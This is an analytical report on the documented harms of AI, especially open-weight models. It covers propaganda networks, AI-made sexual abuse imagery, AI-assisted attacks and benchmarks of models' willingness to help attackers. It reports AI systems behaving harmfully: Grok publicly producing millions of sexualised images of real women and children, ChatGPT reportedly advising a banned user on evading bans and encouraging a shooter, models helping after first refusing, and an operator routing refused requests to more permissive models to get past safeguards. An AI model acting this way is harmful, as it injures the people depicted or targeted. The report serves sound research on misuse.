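CopyCop published more than 19,000 articles a month in its early days (Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*). In May 2024 it registered 120 new sites in three days, mostly about the American election, but by early June their AI-written content had received little or no attention on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). Of 35 American-themed sites that CopyCop registered in January 2025, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media when Recorded Future examined them.

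By contrast, Recorded Future finds that the invented stories, which include forged documents and deepfake "whistleblowers", regularly get high engagement from real users once pro-Russian influencers share them. People at the think tank probably prepared most of these stories. The Llama articles surround them with ordinary news, so a visitor who follows a link finds what looks like a working local newspaper. That may make a forgery more believable, but nobody has measured by how much.

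The French agency did much the same with Claude until Anthropic banned it. Open weights therefore added persistence more than a new ability.

A Chinese campaign against critics of the government may be larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that it involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned of it from updates that a user had shared with ChatGPT. The updates suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with an operation against a foreign prime minister without ChatGPT's help. Locally run models kept the work going, but the campaign still needed hundreds of staff, so AI hasn't replaced many people in it.

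### Persuasive text that few people read

Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* discusses an experiment on what makes a model most persuasive. Training the model further to persuade and instructing it to use a lot of information had the largest effects, which suggests that arguments full of evidence work better than emotional appeals. Anyone with an open-weight model can try both methods. *Weaponising AI* predicts that such models will reshape political campaigns and online propaganda.

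Differences in attention can explain why the field evidence doesn't match that expectation. Experiments recruit participants who have agreed to pay attention, whereas a fake account has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen.

For most operators, better distribution would help far more than a better model, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose AI text changes the minds of 5 per cent of the people who read it attentively. An operation posts 100,000 comments, one comment in ten reaches one real person, and one in 20 of those people reads attentively. That makes 500 attentive readers and 25 changed minds. Making the text twice as persuasive would change another 25 minds, while placing one article where 500,000 people see it would change 1,250 at the original rates.

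The experiments should apply best where the target is already listening. One operation in Anthropic's report, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk politics with his contacts under his name. The contacts apparently didn't realize it wasn't him. The operation was rated only Category Two because the Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not how deeply it affects each person. If AI propaganda becomes much more effective, I expect that to happen first in private conversations like these, where outsiders can't count the views.

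### Harms that nobody would count

AI can also damage elections without a successful fake. In 2024 some voters couldn't tell whether genuine election material was real, according to Stockwell. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing embarrassing but authentic footage as AI-made, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". A list of deepfakes would omit these cases because the footage is real. Sexual deepfakes of female politicians may also discourage women from standing for office.

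Propaganda can have an effect even if no human reads it. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, and Stockwell warns of attempts to plant false material in the data that chatbots learn from. Someone could then get a false claim from a chatbot without visiting the site, and engagement figures would not include that exposure.

Repeated surveys could track distrust over time, but it would be hard to isolate AI's contribution from them. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of the distrust of the media to political polarisation, and newspapers' income also began collapsing long before these models appeared. Warnings about AI may also add to the distrust. During the British election campaign, people wrongly accused a Reform UK candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell says exaggerated talk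 of AI threats helps such theories spread.

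## How far did open-weight image models spread sexual abuse imagery?

Unlike propaganda, which does little harm if nobody reads it, a fake sexual image can hurt the person it depicts even if only a few classmates see it and they know it is fake. One girl, whose classmates made such images of her when she was 14, said she felt the same shame and guilt that a real photograph would have caused (IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026)).

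Sexual abuse imagery is also the harm with the best-documented link to open-weight models, because people share altered image models where researchers can count them.

### From Stable Diffusion to made-to-order models

People faked sexual images with photo-editing software long before AI image generators existed. An app for undressing women in photographs appeared in about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But editing a photograph convincingly took skill, and an app's owner could shut it down.

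Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI published in August 2022, weakened both obstacles. Users could run it privately without filters and retrain a copy to depict a particular person. Anyone who downloaded that copy could then make unlimited pictures of that person.

In June 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-protection charity, reported that people were already using these models to make child sexual abuse imagery. They correctly predicted that sexual images nobody could tell from photographs would be common "in the very near future" (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*). The IWF, the British hotline, had seen its first AI-made abuse images that spring (IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026)). Its analysts used to associate such images with an overly polished look, but by 2025 they were also finding grainy, badly lit ones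 that resembled ordinary snapshots (IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*).

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 verified images of child abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Hendrix, 2023, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). If the model had been closed, its developer could have replaced it. About a year later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

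That download figure comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the fullest count of altered image models so far. The Oxford researchers searched Civitai, a site for sharing such models, and found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model.

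Download counts indicate interest, but they don't measure how many images people made or how many were sexual. Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, for ethical reasons. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but the site forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. The count also leaves out models shared privately.

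Those private exchanges include the worst material. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the IWF found 202 altered models, some of which generated images of identified victims of child abuse. Offenders have also made models from images of a woman who was abused as a small child and is now in her 20s.

The IWF calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for people who make child abuse imagery. Some forums ban members who try to make it with hosted services, for fear that the company could identify them. This is unusually direct evidence that offenders care whether a model is open, though it comes from analysts' observations of certain forums, not from a count of which model made each image.

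### How much child abuse imagery is AI-made?

The IWF's figures for realistic AI-made imagery don't rise steadily.

| Period | Reports containing AI imagery | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 40 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,030 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The numbers of reports for 2024 and 2025 are from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2023 figure is calculated from the IWF's statement that reports rose by 380 per cent in 2024, and assumes that the IWF counted the same kind of report in both years. The number of still images in 2024 is also inferred, from a 14 per cent rise in images and videos combined (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)).

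The number of still images apparently fell by about a third in 2025, while reports more than doubled. One large collection can contain hundreds of images, so a few large finds could explain the high total for 2024. The IWF then found nearly 40 per cent more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

The rise in videos is too large to dismiss in this way, and it came as offenders were starting to use open-source video models. The IWF put 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of videos not made with AI (IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*).

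AI-made material was still a small share of the illegal content the IWF recorded in 2025, at 1 per cent of images and about 5 per cent of videos.

American figures look far more alarming, partly because of how companies find and report abuse imagery. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Companies had no box to tick for AI until October 2023, which probably explains part of the increase in 2024. Most of the increase in 2025 came from Amazon's scans of its training data.

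| Reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse images in training data, reported separately | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse imagery from an uploaded file | 30,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
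| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |

The three rows about users' handling of images add up to roughly 182,000 reports, 2.7 times the total for 2024. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the 22-fold increase in the headline figures.

Neither organisation's data can show what share of the imagery came from open-weight models. NCMEC's reports mostly miss private use. The IWF looks at forums where offenders prefer downloaded models, so it probably sees less of what people do with hosted ones.

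### Classmates

NCMEC says that it and others identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025, and that many of the offenders were people in the child's life, including other children. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In 2024, South Korea discovered networks on Telegram that targeted people at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. More than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers.

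Surveys suggest such cases are not rare. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13 per cent of British teenagers had "experienced" one. In a 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

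None of these figures measures the share of children who have been victims. If two pupils in a school of 1,000 are victims and 150 others hear about it, about 15 per cent of pupils know of a case but only 0.2 per cent are victims. "Experienced" may also include seeing a deepfake of someone else.

Children's own reports come closer to measuring victimisation, but they cover only those who ask for help. In Britain, under-18s can ask a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

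The harm also reaches girls who have never been targeted. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some were posting less online to protect themselves, and compared this to the way girls avoid walking home alone at night.

### Grok

The largest known burst of sexualised AI images came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and didn't depend on anyone downloading a model. On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users of X, his social network, then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

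Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

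The campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised", so its figure for children can't be compared with the IWF's counts of illegal images. This broad definition also makes it hard to compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual images that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A typical Grok image was probably milder than one of those videos, but Grok's images appeared in public on a major social network, and many of the women shown seem to have been ordinary users.

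Grok ran on a company's own servers, and the company could have refused every one of these requests, so abuse on a huge scale doesn't require published weights. Grok did what users asked, as an open-weight model does once its safeguards are removed, but it was much easier to use and had a built-in audience.

The episode also shows that a host can restrict a model it runs. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, it said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Stability AI cannot restrict copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

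But X acted only after an international outcry, and the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made such images even when users warned it that the people shown had not consented (InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026)). In June, journalists found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).

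### Would it have happened anyway?

The marginal risk of open-weight models for sexual imagery seems to vary a lot with the kind of victim. Nobody has measured that risk, so the last column of the table gives this report's judgements.

| Kind of imagery | Usual tools | Harm added by open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made child abuse imagery on dark-web forums | Altered copies of downloaded models | Large |
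| Explicit fakes of celebrities | Downloaded models, along with older face-swapping and editing tools | Moderate |
| Fake nudes of classmates | "Nudify" apps | Unclear |
| Sexualised images on X, January 2026 | Grok | Probably little |

The case is strongest for child abuse imagery because the offenders on these forums avoid the obvious substitute. Some would have found other means, like a British man convicted in 2024 who used commercial 3D software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images and sold them. But few offenders have his skills, and altered models let people without them do something similar.

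How far open-weight models have spread sexual abuse imagery of classmates depends on what nudify apps run on. The apps are hosted services, so the teenagers who use them never download a model, but a small company could build one on a free open-weight model for much less than it would cost to train its own. If most apps are built this way, much of the abuse in schools relies on open-weight models. The first such app predates Stable Diffusion, though, so some would exist without them.

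### Removals and laws

Civitai's record suggests that a website can keep out certain kinds of models if it tries hard enough. The site bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and by its own account it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to depict minors realistically. But they found thousands depicting adult women, with no sign that the women had consented, because the site's rules mainly covered the images it displayed rather than what a model could make.

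The supply of these models was also concentrated. All the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975. Banning the busiest uploaders would probably slow the flow of new models, but offenders can move to places with no rules, as the 202 models on the dark-web forum show.

Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, with up to five years in prison for developing one. South Korea responded to its school cases by making it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes. When the IWF reviewed the subject in March 2026, the United States had no federal law aimed specifically at models made for child abuse imagery, and one district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material. That ruling matters more for downloaded models than for hosted ones, because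 people who run a model on their own computers don't need to send anything to anyone.

It is too early to tell whether the British law works. The bill was still going through Parliament in March, so the rise in images in the first half of 2026 is not evidence that the law failed.

Regulators have concentrated on large platforms. In September Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Jess Asato, a British MP, sued xAI in July over sexualised fakes people had made of her with Grok. Her lawyers describe the case as the first attempt to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer. If she wins, hosted services will have a stronger reason to refuse such requests, but anyone running a private copy of another model could still make these images.

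### Why this isn't a small version of a catastrophe

People who warned about open-weight models were largely right about sexual imagery. Users ran the models without the safeguards, nobody could recall the models, and many people wanted to misuse them. The defensive-diffusion story fits this case poorly, since having an image generator doesn't protect a woman from fake images of her. Hotlines can help websites recognise and block known images, but usually only after somebody has made and shared them.

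A mass-casualty attack would require much more of the attacker. An image model does almost all the work of making a sexual image, whereas someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The motives are also very different, so the fact that many people, including schoolboys, will make sexual images of others is almost no evidence of how many would kill thousands of strangers if they could.

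The harm also grows differently than in Bostrom's story, where a single success can be enough to devastate a civilisation. Ten times as many people making these images would do very roughly ten times as much harm, spread over many victims.

This harm also does little to help us choose between the two stories' predictions about mass killing. By early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already concluded that open-weight models added to the risk of sexual abuse imagery, though they thought the models added little risk in hacking. If both sides expected this imagery to become widespread, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however serious the harm to the people in the pictures.

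## Has AI helped anyone attempt mass killing?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly tied AI to an attack that killed 100 or more people. But people have used AI to prepare much smaller attacks, a few of which killed several people. Where investigators or journalists have named the tool, it has almost always been ChatGPT, a closed model.

### More than 30 cases, more than 70 deaths

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases where someone used AI as an "operational assistant" for a terrorist attack, other extremist activity or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. A Czech news report from November, Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes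 70 mrtvých*, gives the same totals. Since Tech Against Terrorism puts the total at "more than 70", it probably knew of no single AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people.

The count includes school shootings with no political aim. It leaves out plots that police have kept secret and cases where people used AI only for propaganda. A death "linked to" AI isn't necessarily one that AI caused. If a gunman asked a chatbot one question about ammunition and then killed five people, a count like this could include all five.

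Other lists are shorter because they cover fewer places. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, found at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*). C/O Futures, a consultancy, counts six incidents in the United States and Canada up to August 2026. The table shows the best-known cases from these and other sources.

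| Attack or plot | People killed, excluding attackers | Reported use of AI | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January 2025 | 14 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | Looking up public information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks rules | ChatGPT |
| Tira, Israel, March 2025 | 0 | Asking how to carry out an attack | ChatGPT |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | 2 | Alleged help with preparation | ChatGPT |
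| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 0 | Research on explosives | Unnamed chatbot |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 0 | Planning | ChatGPT |
| Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | 11 | Research on rockets and explosives | ChatGPT |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | 8 | Help with guns and planning | ChatGPT |
| Montreal, August 2026 | 0 (police arrested the suspect) | Alleged help with planning | Not disclosed |

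The deadliest attack in the table also has the weakest link to AI. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans, killing 14 people according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). C/O Futures includes the attack, but its list covers cases where AI was "used or implicated", which is a loose test. AI might have helped the driver scout the area, but this kind of attack doesn't require it.

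The cases in the table add up to 35 deaths, so at least half of the deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's count must come from other cases. This makes it hard to judge how much AI contributed overall.

Tech Against Terrorism doesn't say how many of its cases involved open-weight models, and none of the cases in the table is known to have involved one. This absence is better evidence than the similar pattern in hacking, because police usually identify a violent attacker and search their phone and computer, where they could find a downloaded model as well as a ChatGPT history. But news coverage is still biased towards well-known models.

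### The Red Fort bombing

On 10 November 2025 a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. It killed the bomber and 11 others and injured 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency has charged ten people, including the bomber, and says they belonged to an offshoot of al-Qaeda.

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the group behind the Delhi Red Fort car bombing used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. Indian news reports are less clear about whether that research contributed to the car bomb. *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (The Week, 2026) says one of the accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about bomb designs, rockets and explosive mixtures, which India's National Investigation Agency calls the "democratisation of terror technology". *NIA chargesheets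 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (The Pioneer, 2026) connects his use of ChatGPT to rockets and explosive mixtures, and says investigators found the remains of experimental devices in forests in Jammu and Kashmir. The rockets were a separate project from the car bomb.

The group also had other sources of instruction. Investigators recovered several extremist manuals on weapons and explosives, one of which they described as a step-by-step guide (Kumar (2026), in *Red Fort blast accused’s device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA*). ChatGPT may have saved the group time or answered questions that the manuals didn't, but it probably wasn't necessary for the attack.

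The bomber was a doctor and university teacher, and several of the other accused were also medical professionals. Amodei's argument about AI starts from the observation that people with advanced training and good careers rarely want to kill strangers. This group is an exception, and because its members were highly educated, it is a poor example of AI enabling unskilled people to kill.

### Tumbler Ridge

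In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police, according to Novinky.cz. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police.

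The ban didn't end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. An investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found that the chatbot had given tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *GVPanorama*, a newsletter about gun violence, summarises the magazine's findings as showing that ChatGPT's advice helped the shooter build guns and plan the attack (Armed with Reason, 2026). OpenAI faces several lawsuits, so courts may test these claims.

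Weapon designs and advice on making them were available online long before ChatGPT, and school shooters had killed more people without AI than the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. But a chatbot can answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong and, unlike a search engine, it can encourage the person asking. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT as writing, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Nobody can say whether the shooter would have given up without such replies, but an isolated person's resolve may matter as much as their knowledge.

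OpenAI could notice the shooter months before the attack only because the conversations took place with a closed model on its own service, where it could monitor them. It did not tell the police, who might have prevented the attack, so the monitoring saved nobody.

### Old weapons and a new adviser

Sceptics point out that terrorists tend to prefer tools that are cheap, simple and familiar. Broekaret and Clarke object to the assumption that the destructive methods new technology makes possible will transform terrorism, though they accept that new technology has often helped extremists, for example by letting them recruit through social media.

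Most of the cases in the table fit this view. The boy in Pirkkala stabbed three classmates after reportedly using ChatGPT to plan the attack (GNET, a research network on extremism and technology). The 16-year-old from Tira is accused of trying to attack police officers after consulting ChatGPT (AI Incident Database). GNET describes that case as a knife attack too, so both apparently chose about the simplest weapon available even with AI advice.

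In the Las Vegas case, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel. He reportedly used ChatGPT to search for information that was already public (AI Incident Database, *Incident 886*). He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably already had more relevant training than a chatbot of that time could have given him.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues, against the sceptics, that a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that AI is beginning to remove this limit. If he is right, attackers with access to AI should gradually move to more ambitious methods. The Red Fort group tried to, experimenting with rockets and drones, but it killed people with a car bomb, a weapon terrorists have used for decades. The bomber allegedly panicked after police arrested other members, so the group might have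 got further with its rockets with more time.

An established armed group may have more use for AI than a lone teenager does, because it can test advice in the field and already has explosives and people who know how to handle them. ICCT describes a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The militants said their group used chatbots "a lot", including to make its explosive devices more powerful. They may have exaggerated, but if their account is accurate, AI may have contributed to deaths in the Nigerian war that no list attributes to it.

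Attackers who prefer simple tools might still use open-weight models. A small model with its safeguards removed is cheap, easy to use and hard to monitor. It is less convenient than a free app already on the attacker's phone, which may be why ChatGPT appears so often in these cases. Attackers could switch to open-weight models if the companies behind the apps get better at recognising and reporting plotters.

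### What models do when asked

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how readily models help. Its benchmark put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, each prompt a single question in English with no follow-up. The answers fell into several groups:

- **Refusals.** The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time.
- **Warnings followed by help.** In 15 per cent of cases, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.
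- **Usable help.** About a third of the answers gave an attacker something useful beyond what a web search easily finds. These overlap with the 15 per cent above.

The result also depended on how requests were worded. Presenting the same requests as research raised the models' compliance rate from 17 to 42 per cent. This is the problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them. These two changed the overall result only slightly. If each model answered the same number of questions and every compliant answer from these two was usable, the share for the other 25 would be about 28 per cent.

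Among models with their safeguards in place, whether a model was open or closed made less difference. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest. But only four of the benchmark's 27 models were closed.

Tech Against Terrorism considers its figures a conservative estimate, because real users can keep asking after a refusal and it tested only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified. That is a good reason to think models would give more bad answers in real use. But the benchmark graded text and nobody tried to act on it, so the figures don't show that a third of would-be attackers would succeed.

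In a larger test in October, three in five of more than 130 models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that fully answered one in 200 such requests on average would have a 63 per cent chance of failing if it received 200 of them (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A strict standard makes sense because one full answer could be enough for an attacker, but it means the failure rate doesn't show how often the models help.

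Other testers have focused on popular chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-olds planning violence, and eight of ten chatbots helped them (IBTimes UK, *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*). US government investigators, posing as members of the public, also persuaded Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to help them plan two attacks, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid (Meyer 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). Claude had been among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. The investigators may have got further by continuing the conversation, which the benchmark didn't allow.

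These results lower the estimated marginal risk of open-weight models, since an attacker can apparently get a good deal of help without one. Some marginal risk remains, because a closed model's developer can still notice someone planning an attack and close the account.

### Advice is not skill

Carrying out an attack takes more than knowing what to do, most of all in biology. Someone can follow a correct laboratory procedure and still fail because they contaminated a sample or misjudged whether a step had worked. An experienced scientist notices such mistakes from small signs that instructions rarely mention. A chatbot can help with these mistakes only if the user describes what happened, and a beginner often doesn't know which details matter.

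Advice on what to try after each failure can partly make up for a lack of experience, and ChatGPT reportedly helped with the guns in Tumbler Ridge in this way. But a beginner can see at once that a gun doesn't fire, while a failed biology experiment may look the same as a successful one for days.

Early studies with human participants mostly measured planning. The 2023 exercise by Gopal and colleagues had no comparison group using only a search engine. The research organisation RAND added such a group in a January 2024 study. Twelve small teams spent seven weeks writing plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

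RAND's result is weak evidence about 2026 models. RAND tested far less capable models, and with only 12 teams it could have missed even a fairly large benefit. A written plan also can't show whether the team that wrote it could have carried it out.

To measure hands-on skill, researchers must put beginners in a real laboratory, give them harmless tasks that require similar techniques, and randomly choose which of them may use AI. Such trials need many participants because few beginners complete difficult laboratory work, with or without help. Suppose 5 per cent succeed with a search engine and 10 per cent with AI. With 100 people in each group, that would mean about five successes against ten, a difference that can easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

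A finding of "no significant difference" from a small trial would therefore be compatible with AI doubling the number of people who can do the work, or with AI making no difference at all. Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by recording how far each one gets, since many more people complete some of the steps than all of them. But partial progress is harder to interpret, because someone who completes four steps out of five still hasn't produced a pathogen.

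Doubling a very small number of capable attackers still leaves very few, but in Bostrom's story one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The scientists who used Claude

None of the cases in the table is known to have involved a pathogen or toxin. The most detailed public account of worrying biological work done with AI is the biology chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic says it knows of no company that had previously published this kind of evidence from its own platform.

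The people in the chapter's five cases were all working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm. It was worried because the research could be used for either medicine or weapons, and because the users had hidden their locations to get around its ban on access from certain countries.

| Research | What Claude did | How Anthropic's safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
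| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later edited research documents and helped build the platform the scientists used | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
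| A collection of venom toxins, mainly for new medicines | Helped build the collection and a program for designing new versions | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

The bird flu project is the most alarming of these, since the researcher planned to introduce changes associated with spread between mammals and probably had access to the virus. But Anthropic judged that the AI's contribution was limited and mostly clerical. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the older models that didn't refuse the work couldn't do biology at an expert level. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its safeguards worked, though its account of what those models could do seems plausible.

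The grant application on smallpox-like viruses was written with a much stronger model. An hour is very little time to write a complete proposal with a hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. It isn't clear how good the proposal was, and writing one is a small part of a research project. But if models make experts faster at many such tasks, they could speed up a state weapons programme even if they never help a novice.

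That would be a different danger from the one in the version of the vulnerable-world story about individuals and small groups, because these scientists already had laboratories, training and institutional support. The chapter therefore doesn't show whether AI can turn an untrained person into a capable attacker. Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. It has put stronger safeguards on the newest models as a precaution.

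Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the five cases are not evidence that AI-assisted biological threats are imminent.

The mosquito-borne virus case is the most relevant to open-weight models. The scientists reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator also set up the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those were open-weight, but a downloaded model would have served the same purpose. If the scientists had used one from the start, Anthropic would never have received the blocked request that led it to the platform.

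## Does the absence of a mass-casualty attack tell us anything?

The absence of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack is strong evidence against the view that one would happen every year, but almost no evidence against the view that one would happen every 50 or 100 years. The experts who have quantified the risk are much closer to the second view.

### The calculation

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. *T* is about 3.4 for the period from July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2, to December 2026.

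Someone who expected one AI-enabled mass-casualty attack a year would have put the chance of seeing none in 3.4 years at e^(−3.4), or about 3 per cent. Someone who thought the rate was close to zero would have put it at nearly 100 per cent. A reader who first found the two views equally plausible should now give the first a probability of about 3 per cent (0.033 ÷ 1.033).

The absence of a mass-casualty attack nearly refutes the view that one would happen every year, but few people held that view. Neither Amodei's 2023 forecast nor that of Gopal and colleagues implied it.

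A more moderate story involves lower probabilities. The most useful estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

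If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in 3.4 years is 99 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, it is 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.96, so a reader who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 49 per cent. It would take about 90 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower rate by three to one.

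The two rates can be compared only because they refer to the same event. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a thousand times as deadly as the smallest mass-casualty attack, so the experts' 1.5 per cent can't meaningfully be compared with somebody else's rate for attacks that kill 100. The event can also be an accident. In the institute's follow-up survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases.

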